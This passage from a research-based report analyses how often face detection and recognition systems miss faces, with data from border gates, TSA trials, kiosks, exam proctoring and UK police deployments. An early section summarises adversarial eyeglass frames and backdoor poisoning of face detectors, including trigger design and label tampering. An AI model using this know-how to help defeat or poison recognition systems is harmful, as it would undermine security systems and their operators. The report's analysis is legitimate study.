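When Singh and colleagues attacked only one stage, they always fooled that stage but fooled the other less than half the time. They treat this as a weakness of single-stage attacks, and it is one for an impersonator, who needs to pass both stages. But a person who wants to walk past a street camera unrecognized needs only one stage to fail, so for her a joint attack is mainly a backup in case the detector finds her face.

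The experiment was small and its conditions were favourable. Singh and colleagues had full access to both the detector and the matcher, and they added the frames to image files instead of printing them. A person wearing the frames in front of a camera would have to keep both scores on the right side of their thresholds while moving.

### Hidden triggers in the detector

A detector can also fail because someone tampered with its training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a model to behave differently when a chosen pattern, called a trigger, appears in the picture. Without the trigger, the model works almost normally, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the problem.

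Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues describe two backdoors for face detectors in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2025) and *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025). In both backdoors, the attacker poisons some of the training pictures by adding a trigger and changing the labels to match. They poisoned 10% of the detectors' training pictures when the trigger was a small patch and 5% when it was a faint pattern over a wider area.

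The first backdoor creates false faces. The attacker pastes the trigger somewhere in a training picture and labels it as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trained detector then reports a face wherever the trigger appears.

The second backdoor shifts the landmarks on a real face. The attacker puts the trigger on each face in a poisoned picture and rotates the labelled landmarks by 30 degrees. When the trigger appears on a face, the trained detector still finds the face but misplaces the landmarks, and alignment rotates the face to fit them. A tilt of 30 degrees is more than 20 times the tilt that one misplaced eye caused in the five-landmark example, and it probably distorts the embedding far more.

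Le Roux and colleagues wanted to know whether a backdoor in one part of a system could affect its final decision. They tested 15 attacks on 20 combinations of detector, matcher and liveness check (a program that tries to reject photographs and masks). They measured how often an attack survived the whole system:

survival rate = detection score × share passing the liveness check × false match rate

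The detection score here is average precision on faces carrying the trigger. If this score is 0.98, the liveness check passes half of the faces, and the matcher wrongly accepts a fifth of those that pass, the survival rate is 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor can be enough to defeat the whole system, and that the matcher may not be the most useful part to attack.

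The study covers impersonation attacks and explicitly excludes attempts to avoid detection. In some of the attacks, an insider registers with the system while wearing the trigger, and other people wearing it may then match the insider's stored face. Shifted landmarks might also help someone avoid a match, but the study was not designed to test this.

Such an attack requires poisoning the training data or supplying the finished model, so nobody can carry it out just by wearing something. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that require altered training data far from feasible, because attackers often know little about the system they want to fool. Le Roux and colleagues argue that companies commonly pay others to collect data and train models, which gives a dishonest supplier an opportunity. Both points are reasonable, but the second describes a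 risk to the company buying the system, and does not help a protester or traveller who has no connection with the supplier.

A trigger can still be something a person wears, so it is easy to confuse with the accessories and patches in earlier tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* examined seven physical objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 pictures of 10 volunteers. An object works as a trigger only on a model that someone has trained to respond to it. The computed cheek patches work on detectors that nobody has tampered with, because they exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

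## How often do checkpoints, phones and online exams fail to find a willing person's face?

The best checkpoint systems get a usable picture of more than 99% of willing people, but others have failed with 7% or more. In a 2019 test of US boarding gates, about 20% of travellers were not photographed. The testers blamed faulty equipment and airline staff who skipped the photograph, and did not name undetected faces as a cause. Phone makers and exam companies publish few comparable figures.

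### Missing photographs at the boarding gate

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares travellers' faces with stored photographs as they board international flights. In late 2017 it was piloting this on about ten flights a day at nine airports. *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reports that the software matched 98% of passengers who had both a new photograph and a stored one, but confirmed the identity of only 85% of all passengers in the pilot.

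Missing photographs account for most of the gap. In December 2017 the cameras captured no photograph of about 15% of passengers, and the software matched 98.1% of those it could compare. By the false rejection formula, the system should have failed on

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.019 = 0.166, or 16.6% of passengers.

The auditors' figure was 17.3%. About 1% of passengers had no stored photograph to match, which explains the difference.

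The auditors also warned that the rate of missing photographs had tripled from 5% in September. The 5% figure doesn't fit their other results. If the cameras had photographed 95% of passengers in September and the software had matched 99.3% of them, it would have confirmed about 94%, but the reported confirmation rate was 86.5%. That rate fell only from 87.3% in August to 82.7% in December, so the problem probably grew much less than the auditors warned.

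They found causes that had little to do with faces, such as the cameras' dependence on wireless networks that weakened when crowds of passengers went online. At Dulles airport near Washington, one camera needed five restarts during a single flight, and more than 40 passengers boarded without a face check. In Atlanta, an airline stopped the checks early to avoid a delay, and about 120 people boarded unchecked. In December, poor connections prevented CBP from processing 13 flights, and its officers could not process 18. The rate of missing photographs that month ranged from 1.9% in Miami to 26% in Boston. Differences in networks and staffing could easily produce that range.

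Other passengers had a photograph but did not match. People under 29 made up 18% of passengers but 36% of failed matches, and people over 70 made up 4% of passengers but 10% of failed matches. Each group failed about two and a half times as often as everyone else. CBP attributed this partly to old stored photographs, since a face can change a lot in the years after a passport picture is taken.

### The target that CBP dropped

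CBP's testers ran a formal trial in May and June 2019, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020).

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |
| Photographed travellers matched correctly | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers matched to the wrong person | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |

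Together, the first two results mean that the system identified about 78% of the travellers it was supposed to. A perfect matcher would have raised this only to 80%.

The testers blamed camera outages, misconfigured equipment at the gates, and airline agents who waved through families and people in wheelchairs to save time. They did not report how much each cause contributed, so some missed faces may be among the 20%. They also advised CBP to set standards to ensure that cameras could photograph people of all heights, which suggests that some travellers stood in front of a working camera but didn't appear properly in the picture.

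GAO staff watched five flights. On one, the software could not match about a quarter of the travellers, even after repeated attempts. CBP found that the cameras and lighting had produced pictures too poor to match. A test would normally count these travellers as photographed but unmatched, although a better matcher might not have matched them either.

CBP did not fix the capture rate. Airlines take part voluntarily, and CBP did not want to tell them which cameras to buy. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), a web page that tracks the auditors' recommendations, records that DHS approved new requirements in November 2022 with no capture target. CBP now sends airlines regular performance reports and checks match rates on a random sample of two flights per airport each week.

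The 2019 result appears to be the most recent public capture rate for boarding gates. Since 26 December 2025, a rule has allowed CBP to photograph all non-citizens who enter or leave the country. If the equipment fails, staff will board travellers manually and the travel record will contain no biometric confirmation (Federal Register, 2025). The rule gives the accuracy of face comparison as above 98%, but that figure comes from NIST's 2019 tests of matching software, which did not measure how many travellers the cameras miss. *DHS expands biometric entry exit* (Biometric Update) reports CBP's count that about 0.28% of departing air travellers opt out, which is too few to explain a shortfall like the one in 2019.

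Results are better at passport control, where an officer is present. Biometric Update's *DHS audit urges upgrade of biometric vetting for noncitizens and asylum seekers* gives a technical match rate of 99.7% for arrivals by air as of March 2023. If CBP calculated this rate the same way as the one for boarding gates, it leaves out anyone without a usable photograph.

### A checkpoint where the detector was at fault

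The clearest airport evidence of a failing detector comes from a prototype. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that DHS tested the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) identity checks with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. At the standard machines, which compare a traveller with the photograph on an identity card, both capture and matching worked more than 99% of the time.

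TSA's other system, PreCheck Touchless Identity, was still a pilot. Its matcher was also right more than 99% of the time, but its capture step worked only 93% of the time, a problem DHS traced to the face detector. Out of 1,000 willing travellers, the capture step would fail for 70, and the matching step would fail for fewer than 10 of the remaining 930.

The detector was right between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on skin tone and self-reported race, gender and age, according to the DHS report quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. TSA quickly let staff take the photograph by hand, which added two to three seconds per traveller, and planned to install a better detector later in 2025.

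Differences in matching were smaller. In some of CBP's systems they ranged from less than one percentage point to three, and every group's success rate was at least 97%. DHS had designed the tests to detect differences of at least five points, so it couldn't tell whether these were real.

### The Technology Rallies

DHS has also compared commercial products in public trials called the Biometric Technology Rallies. Volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint at a test centre in Maryland, and the equipment has to photograph and identify them within seconds without help from staff. HSToday reported that by the first Rally in 2018, match failures had become less common, but many systems still failed to capture a face quickly. In that trial, 364 volunteers each made 12 passes through the systems, for a total of 4,368.

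The 2021 Rally tested every pairing of five camera systems with ten matchers on 601 volunteers. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that, on average, the systems identified 95% of people without masks. The worst results were 79% for men and 81% for women. With the best camera, Paravision's matcher identified people of every skin tone without error.

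Three-quarters of the errors occurred when the system took the photograph and one quarter during matching. If the split was the same for people without masks, capture failed for about 3.75% of them and matching failed for about 1.25%. Capture errors can be missed faces, but also cameras that reacted too slowly or pictures too poor to use, so by this estimate the average detector missed at most about 3.75% of their faces.

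At the Department of Homeland Security's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, volunteers walked through the test in groups of two or four. The best system identified 97% of them in less than two seconds per person. The camera was again the main source of error, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*.

Experts choose which products take part in these tests, so an airport that buys the cheapest camera on the market may do worse. The volunteers also know they are there to be photographed. But many of the errors come from the demand for speed, and a system that allowed each person half a minute would probably miss fewer people.

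### Two kiosks and the same 624 people

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, traced one such failure to its cause. They had the same 624 volunteers use two kiosks for processing travellers, both already in limited use and intended by their operators for wide installation. System A failed to acquire two volunteers (0.32%), and System B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Everyone used System B second, so practice should have improved its result.

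System A had a detector that its maker kept secret. System B used Viola-Jones cascades from OpenCV, one for frontal faces and one for eyes. Adam Harvey thought that security systems had dropped this kind of detector by about 2016, but evidently some still used it.

System B's failures included pictures that its quality check had rejected, so the detector may not have been the cause. To find out, Cook and colleagues ran three freely available detectors on the pictures System A had taken and on careful portraits of the same volunteers, taken against a grey background without glasses or hats.

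| Detector | Faces missed in System A's pictures | Faces missed in the portraits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's Viola-Jones cascade | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| dlib, which uses histograms of oriented gradients | 4.02% | 0% |
| A small neural detector, also usable in OpenCV | 0% | 0% |

The cascade missed about as many faces in System A's pictures as System B had failed to acquire, which is strong though indirect evidence that the detector caused those failures. Earlier tests could have overlooked the problem if they used only passport-style portraits, in which the cascade missed just two of 624 people.

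All three detectors are old, and the neural one dates from 2018 at the latest, so finding all 622 faces in System A's pictures did not require any recent advances.

### Skin tone, glasses and hats

System B failed far more often on some groups than on others. It failed to acquire 15.4% of people wearing glasses and 3.3% of those without them. It also failed on 24.1% of people with something on their heads and 4.6% of those with nothing. Cook and colleagues also measured each volunteer's skin lightness with a colour meter at both temples. The kiosk failed on 17.7% of those with the darkest skin and on nobody in one of the lighter groups.

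These traits overlap, since older people wear glasses more often, for example. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait with the others held constant. For the OpenCV cascade on System A's pictures, the result was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.00 − 1.00 × L + 1.46 × H + 2.00 × G

Here p is the chance that the detector misses the face, and L is skin lightness in standard deviations above the average. H is 1 if the person wears a head covering and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if the person wears glasses and 0 otherwise.

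For the darkest skin in the sample (L = −2.87), without glasses or a head covering, the right-hand side of the formula is −1.13, which gives a miss rate of 24%. For the lightest skin (L = 1.89), the miss rate is 0.28%. Glasses raise the calculated rate for the darkest skin to about 70%, but this is a rough extrapolation because few volunteers can have had both the darkest skin and glasses.

The 24% and 0.28% in Cook and colleagues' summary come from the experiment with the cascade and System A's pictures, though readers could easily take them for the failure rates of a kiosk in use. For System B itself, the model gives failure rates of 8.0% for the darkest skin and 0.45% for the lightest. That is still a large difference, and travellers can't avoid it by removing something, as they could with a hat.

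Skin lightness predicted the failures better than self-reported race did. Cook and colleagues think this is due to how cameras record dark skin. The cascade found nearly all the same people in good-quality portraits, which supports this explanation. For dlib, height mattered even more than skin. Its predicted miss rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteer to 22.8% for the tallest, perhaps because tall people's faces were at an awkward angle to the camera.

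Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, had made such failures widely known years earlier. As a student at MIT, she found that face-tracking software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her experience showed that the problem existed, but not how common it was. *Gender Shades*, the study she and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, measured how often commercial software misclassified people's gender, not how often it failed to detect their faces.

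Dooley and colleagues tested face detection in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022). They added noise, blur and other damage to photographs, then ran about five million pictures through research detectors and commercial services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The damage caused more errors for people with darker skin, older people and people who looked masculine. But they compared the result for each damaged picture with the result for the undamaged one, so they measured how much the damage worsened detection, not how many people a camera misses.

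In the 2021 Rally, the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin (Biometric Update, *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*). Sirotin (2022), who worked on the tests, reported that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst had a gap of 10 percentage points. A buyer could therefore avoid most of the gap by choosing a better system, but these figures combine capture and matching, so they don't show which stage produced it.

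### Medical masks

In 2020, NIST drew masks onto existing photographs and tested 89 matchers that companies had built before the pandemic. The best failed to match about 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% of bare ones. Many otherwise good matchers failed on 20% to 50%. Some also failed more often to extract any features from masked faces, which would count as a failure to acquire at a real checkpoint.

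Products seem to have improved quickly. The median system at the 2020 Rally identified 77% of people wearing masks, and Biometric Update reported an average of 86% in 2021. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average, and the two trials may have included different products. Masks still lowered the 2021 systems' identification rate by nine percentage points.

If three-quarters of the errors with masks also occurred at the camera, the systems failed to capture 10.5% of masked people and failed to match another 3.5%. The actual split in the DHS test may have been different, since a mask hides features used in both capture and matching. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, even plain masks caused many matching errors.

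These figures are about five years old, and nobody appears to have published a mask test of similar size in 2025 or 2026. Developers have since had time to train on masked faces, so current systems probably do better.

### Phones and selfies

Apple states that the chance of a random stranger unlocking an iPhone with Face ID is less than one in a million. It does not appear to publish how often Face ID fails to recognise the phone's owner, or how many of those failures happen because it doesn't detect a face. Since 2022, owners of newer iPhones have been able to unlock them while wearing a mask, because the software can use the area around the eyes. This shows that Apple considered masks a common cause of failure, but it doesn't show how often they caused one.

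Banks and government agencies often ask people to prove their identity with a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. As part of its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, DHS measured how well products for this task matched the selfie to the picture on the document. Many systems had trouble extracting usable face data, particularly from the documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. A system may therefore detect the applicant's own face easily but miss the small printed one, in which case taking another selfie would not help.

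DHS tested document checks, face matching and fake detection in separate phases, and kept the companies' names secret. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* points out that this makes the results harder to interpret. A customer can't look up how often a particular product rejects honest applicants.

### Online exams

Exam software monitors students through their laptop cameras and typically flags a recording if it detects no face or more than one. A missed face can stop a student from starting the exam or make it look as if she has left her seat. Unlike a traveller at a gate, she may have nobody nearby to correct the error, and she has to deal with it while the exam is being timed.

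In 2021 the student researcher Lucy Satheesan examined the code of Proctorio, a widely used exam program, and concluded that it relied on face detection models from OpenCV. Satheesan then ran those models on nearly 11,000 photographs from FairFace, a public collection balanced by race. The models missed 57% of the Black faces, as the news site Motherboard reported, and more than a quarter of the faces in every other group.

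Miss rates that high for every group suggest that faces in the photographs were harder to detect than faces in a typical laptop camera view, so 57% is a poor estimate of the share of Black students the software would miss. The difference between groups is more credible, especially since Cook and colleagues later found the same pattern with an OpenCV detector and real volunteers. But Satheesan ran the models on image files and did not test the complete program during an exam.

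*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) examined real exams at a US university that used a different program, Respondus Monitor. The software flagged students with darker skin for review more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often. A student can trigger a flag by looking away or moving out of view, so the flags alone don't prove that the detector missed faces.

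It is difficult to establish why software fails to find a particular person's face, as a case in the Netherlands shows. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio, which monitored her online exams, repeatedly failed to find her face and that she had to shine a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so her university had to prove that it had not discriminated. In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had proved this.

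Exam companies could measure this more directly because they have recordings of the exams. A person could watch the recordings and count how often the software reported no face when the student was in front of the camera. No exam company appears to have published such a count by skin tone.

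## How well do street cameras find and match faces?

In the largest British test, a police system recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks past its cameras. When the same software searched with still photographs of the same people, it ranked the right person first every time. With stricter detection settings, the recognition rate on the street was 85%, and in at least three-fifths of the failures the system had found the face but scored it too low. Results are much worse on long-range footage, where a specialised matcher recognised the person in 42% of clips at a fairly strict threshold. Police counts of alerts and arrests can't provide these rates, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

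### Distance, crowds and darkness

A street camera has to cover many moving people who have no reason to look at it, whereas a boarding gate photographs one person at a time, close up and facing the camera. The street camera's operator also has to choose between a wide view and faces that appear large in the image.

South Wales Police faced this choice when they first used live face recognition, at the Champions League football final in June 2017. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, report that the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, at first ignored any face with fewer than 80 pixels between the eyes. Adults' pupils are about 6.3 cm apart, so at that setting a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers only

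1,920 / 80 × 6.3 cm = 151 cm, or about 1.5 metres of street.

On the second day the police lowered the minimum to 40 pixels, which doubles the width to about 3 metres. Davies and colleagues infer that operators had been zooming in so far that they lost most of the scene.

Crowds also overloaded the computers, making the software freeze, lag and crash, so the police reduced the number of faces it examined. They began with a limit of 10 faces per frame at 30 frames per second, or 300 faces a second, and eventually settled on 5 faces per frame at 10 frames per second, or 50 a second. NEC later recommended 20 a second.

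These limits reduce the number of chances to recognise each person. Suppose 20 faces are in view, each person is visible for three seconds, and the software picks faces at random. At 300 faces a second, it examines each person 45 times on average. At 50 faces a second, this falls to seven or eight times, and at 20 to three.

In fading light, the cameras increased their sensitivity, which made the picture grainier and the faces harder to detect. Mounting cameras high up also caused problems. The police also searched for suspects by running stills from security cameras through NEC's software, which often did poorly when the camera had recorded the face from the side or at an angle.

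In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how position and light affect the detection of a whole person. They filmed someone standing at three distances, from 2.5 to 10 metres, and at eight angles, with the camera at three heights. They recorded each position for a minute at different times of day and averaged the detector's confidence scores.

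In the afternoon, the detector Faster R-CNN scored at least 0.99 in every position. At night, with the camera 1.8 metres high and the person 5 metres away, it scored 1.0 from the front but 0.55 from one side. Another detector, YOLOv3, was more sensitive to distance. With a low camera in the afternoon, its score for a person facing the camera fell from 0.96 at 2.5 metres to 0.45 at 10 metres.

The scores don't measure face detection. In that same night-time position, Faster R-CNN also scored 1.0 when the person's back was turned and no face was visible. The averages cover only the boxes the detector reported, so frames in which it missed the person would not have lowered them.

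### What alerts and arrests leave out

Davies and colleagues followed the South Wales deployments until March 2018. The watchlists usually held 600 to 800 faces, and 1,200 at the Champions League final. The police first set the matching threshold at 0.55, which produced very many false alerts. When they increased it to 0.60, the system raised very few alerts, and they later used 0.57 and 0.59.

Across all events, the system raised 2,900 alerts, and operators judged 144 of them correct. The evaluation lists 2,755 as false, but this total seems to include alerts that nobody resolved. A separate breakdown lists 2,034 confirmed false alerts and 690 with an unknown outcome. It leaves out most matches with police staff whom the force had put on the list as a test.

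The share of correct alerts rose from 3% at the football final to 46% at rugby matches in early 2018, after NEC supplied new software and the operators gained experience. This is an improvement for people whom officers might otherwise stop by mistake, but it doesn't show that the system was finding more of the people on its list.

Suppose ten people on a watchlist walk past two systems. One finds nine of them and raises ten false alerts, so 47% of its alerts are correct. The other finds one and raises one false alert, so 50% of its alerts are correct. By this measure the second system looks slightly better, although it misses nine of the ten people.

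Arrests are an even less direct measure, because they depend on what officers do after an alert. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes used data from both major British police trials, in South Wales and London. They argue that police discretion shapes what the technology achieves, and that the technology influences how officers use their discretion. The University of Essex's 2019 evaluation of the London trials also relied on observing deployments. Observers can see whether officers stopped the right person after an alert, but they can't recognise a wanted stranger who didn't trigger one.

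At first, South Wales Police didn't know how many faces the system had compared without finding a match. In late 2017 NEC supplied a counter called Flow, which recorded this number. This made it easier to judge how common false alerts were relative to the number of faces compared, but Flow counted only faces that the detector had found.

Police searches using stills give some idea of how many pictures fail before matching. Between October 2017 and March 2018, officers submitted 1,524 requests, and the software rejected the picture as too poor in 1,044 of them, or 69%. Many officers had photographed a screen with their phones instead of sending the original recording, so the cameras caused only part of the problem.

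### Seven volunteers at a rugby match

To find out how many people the live system missed, Davies and colleagues put seven volunteers on the watchlist at a Wales–Italy rugby match in March 2018. The volunteers walked past the cameras more than 90 times in all, at different speeds and wearing different accessories, and noted the time of each walk. The researchers then checked these times against the system's log.

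The system matched 76% of the walks. Davies and colleagues also give a figure of 81%, which excludes one condition in which the volunteers strolled straight towards the camera. The system missed them unusually often there, and nobody could explain why. The 76% figure is better because this is the most ordinary way of walking down a street, and a surprising result is not a good reason to exclude it.

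One volunteer was blinking and trying not to laugh in his stored photograph, and the system missed him on half of his walks. A baseball cap pulled low and glasses that hid the eyes also caused problems. When all seven volunteers walked past together, the system found them all, even though it examined at most five faces per frame. With so few people, one bad photograph has a large effect on the overall result, which the researchers call a very rudimentary indication of accuracy.

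### 405 volunteers in London and Cardiff

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran a much larger test in the summer of 2022 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It placed 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 in the crowds at five real deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Most of the volunteers came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. About 132,000 other people walked towards the cameras on those days.

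The volunteers were not on the police's live watchlists, so they did not disrupt the operation. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, about 4,000 times in total. The testers then ran the recorded video through NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that both forces used. Their watchlist contained the volunteers and about 178,000 police custody images. They used such a long list to get enough false alerts to study, and calculated how many a normal list of 10,000 would produce.

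| Matching threshold | Detection settings | Walks on which the volunteer was recognised | False alerts per walk, list of 178,000 | False alerts per walk, list of 10,000 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | Strict | 79% | 0% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | Strict | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | Strict | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60 | Looser | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | Strict | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
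| 0.56 | Strict | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Mansfield's main result is that NeoFace recognised 89% of people at its default threshold of 0.60. In an earlier test over four deployments, previous versions of the software recognised about 72% of people on lists of 2,000 to 4,000.

The table also shows that, with strict detection settings, the system failed to obtain a usable face on at most 6% of walks. It recognised volunteers on 94% of walks at a threshold of 0.56, which it could not have done without finding their faces. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised them on 85%. On the 9% of walks where it recognised them only at the lower threshold, it had found the face, but the best score was between 0.56 and 0.60.

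The detection settings still affected recognition. When the testers kept the matching threshold at 0.60 but accepted less clear or less frontal faces from London, recognition rose from 85% to 89%. On the additional walks where people were recognized, the stricter settings had discarded the frames needed for a match. These settings combine detection with quality filtering, so the result doesn't show whether a better detector alone would have helped.

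In Cardiff the cameras failed when the temperature reached 33 °C. The police replaced them with a single camera without the usual adjustments, and the faces in its pictures were smaller and turned further from the camera. Recognition was much lower until the testers reran the recording with settings that accepted such faces. It then rose to 94%, the best result of the five deployments. A system can therefore miss many people because of a setting that worked well with a different camera.

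Several conditions made the task easier than usual. The testers took the volunteers' stored photographs during the same deployments, so the faces had not aged, and they told the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. All five days were bright and sunny. But many volunteers wore sunglasses or sunhats, and video compression may have made recognition slightly harder than on live video.

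### False alerts are a separate error

A missed face cannot cause a false alert, so detecting more faces creates more chances to wrongly match a passer-by to somebody on the list. With the looser detection settings, the number of walks that ended in a false match rose from ten to twelve.

Mansfield estimates that, at a threshold of 0.60 and with a list of 10,000 faces, the system would raise one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass. That is about six on a day with 35,000 passers-by, like one of those on Oxford Street. At 0.56, the system would find more people on its list but raise about 23 false alerts on such a day. These estimates are rough because only seven of the volunteers accounted for all twelve false matches.

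False alerts also affected some groups more than others at low thresholds. At 0.56, 33 volunteers were matched to a stranger at least once, of whom 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were White, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. At 0.60, the seven people affected were too few to establish a difference between groups, and at 0.64 there were no false matches. Mansfield recommends a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

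The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* summarises the test for the public and reports no demographic variation in searches with still photographs. This is correct for finding the right person, which the software did every time. But Mansfield also compared the photographs with those of strangers, and 17 volunteers had a photograph that scored at least 0.56 against somebody else. Eleven of the 17 were Black. An officer looking through a list of candidates with no score threshold would see such strangers too.

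### Whom the system missed

At a threshold of 0.60 and with the looser settings, the system recognised Asian volunteers on 91% of walks, White volunteers on 89% and Black volunteers on 86%. It recognised Black women least often, on 83% of walks, compared with 90% for everyone else. Mansfield calculated that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 5.1% of the time if the system recognised the groups equally well. This is just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance, so he classes the system as equitable on this measure.

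Mansfield's conclusion follows from the rule he had set in advance, but it is weak evidence that the system works equally well for Black women. Only 60 took part, and a test that small could easily fail to confirm a real difference. He also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, which increases the risk that one of them looks important by chance.

The effect of crowds is clearer. The system recognised volunteers on 91% of walks when no more than 70 people a minute were coming towards the camera, and on 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77% of walks and taller ones on 91%. Mansfield thinks that taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. If so, these failures happened at the detection stage, and no matcher could have prevented them.

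This probably also explains part of the difference between age groups. The system recognised people under 21 on 84% of walks and those over 42 on 93%. Most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came on the busiest day, so the test can't separate the effect of age from those of height and crowding.

### Official tests in 2025 and 2026

The NPL's 2022 recordings have become the standard material for official British tests. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) used them to evaluate Apollo 4, Corsight's live recognition system. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* confirms that the method was also the same. Corsight and NEC can therefore be compared fairly, but the newer test covers only the same sunny days and has no footage of a dark winter evening.

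Other tests concern searches with stored pictures. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Cognitec's software, which searches the Police National Database. In the Home Office's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, officials acknowledged that the test had found bias and said they had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Bias in these searches may matter a great deal to people wrongly suggested as suspects, but it doesn't show how many faces a street camera misses.

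The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticised the Metropolitan Police for not publishing any evaluation of racial or gender bias before their first live trials of face recognition.

### Long-range footage

BRIAR is a US intelligence research programme on recognising people from far away and from above. Its test footage includes faces blurred by movement and by hot, turbulent air. In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) used this footage to test a matcher designed for small, poor-quality faces. The matcher compared 5,435 video clips of 260 people with clear photographs of 615 people.

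FaceMoE recognised 81% of true pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match in 100 comparisons. It recognised 61% at one in 1,000 and 42% at one in 10,000. At that last threshold, a similar matcher not trained on BRIAR's footage recognised 34%.

Even that threshold is too lenient for a watchlist. A search of 1,000 faces would produce at least one false match about 9.5% of the time, by the formula in the first section. A street system would therefore need a stricter threshold and would miss more than the 58% that FaceMoE missed.

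These figures say little about detection, because Narayan and Patel used the part of the test in which the clips include a face. A system in use would also have to find that face. They examined examples of FaceMoE's failures and identified five main causes:

- faces smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels
- heads turned or tilted by more than 60 degrees
- masks, caps or scarves over much of the face
- distortion from turbulent air, and motion blur
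- clips in which the person never faces the camera

They don't report how many failures each cause produced. All five causes could plausibly make detection harder too, so a system using the same footage may miss some of these faces before matching begins.

Narayan and Patel also shrank clear photographs to measure the effect of size alone. The matcher had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

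| Picture size | Easier photographs (LFW) | Photographs taken years apart (AgeDB) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 99.6% | 92.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 96.1% | 70.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 80.8% | 56.2% |

The paper describes the loss as minimal, which is true down to 32 pixels for the easier photographs. At 8 pixels, the result for people who had aged between photographs is little better than guessing. A watchlist photograph may also be years old, so the second column is a better guide to how small a useful face can be. Motion blur and turbulence, which were absent from the shrunken photographs, would make recognition harder still.

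### Ceiling cameras

*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents pictures of 223 people taken by a dome camera inside a building. Many of the pictures show blurred, tilted or partly hidden faces. The researchers used MTCNN to find the faces, then used a matcher to pick the closest match from clear photographs of 130 people.

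The matcher chose correctly for 62.6% of the pictures. Software that sharpens faces before matching raised this to 70.1% at best. The improvement may be smaller for new people, because the training pictures apparently included everyone in the test. The researchers describe the two groups as separate, but they list 130 people in the test set and all 223 people in the collection in the training set. This doesn't affect the 62.6%, which they measured without sharpening.

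Das and colleagues show six frames in which MTCNN either missed the face or marked a hand or a toe as a face. They give no miss rate and don't explain how they counted pictures in which MTCNN found no face, so we can't tell how much of the 37.4% error came from detection. The matcher had no threshold, so it had to name somebody every time. With a threshold, it would have rejected some of its correct choices as too uncertain.

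### How far portraits are from the street

NIST's tests of portraits and border photographs suggest a much smaller problem. Even the algorithm ranked 112th missed only 1.08% of true pairs (see the first section). The table compares this with results from cameras in use. Because the tasks and thresholds differ, only the large gaps are meaningful.

| Pictures | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Border photographs, NIST | One-to-one, one false match in a million | 98.9% |
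| Phone photographs taken for the NPL test | Search of about 178,000 images, threshold 0.66 | 99.6% |
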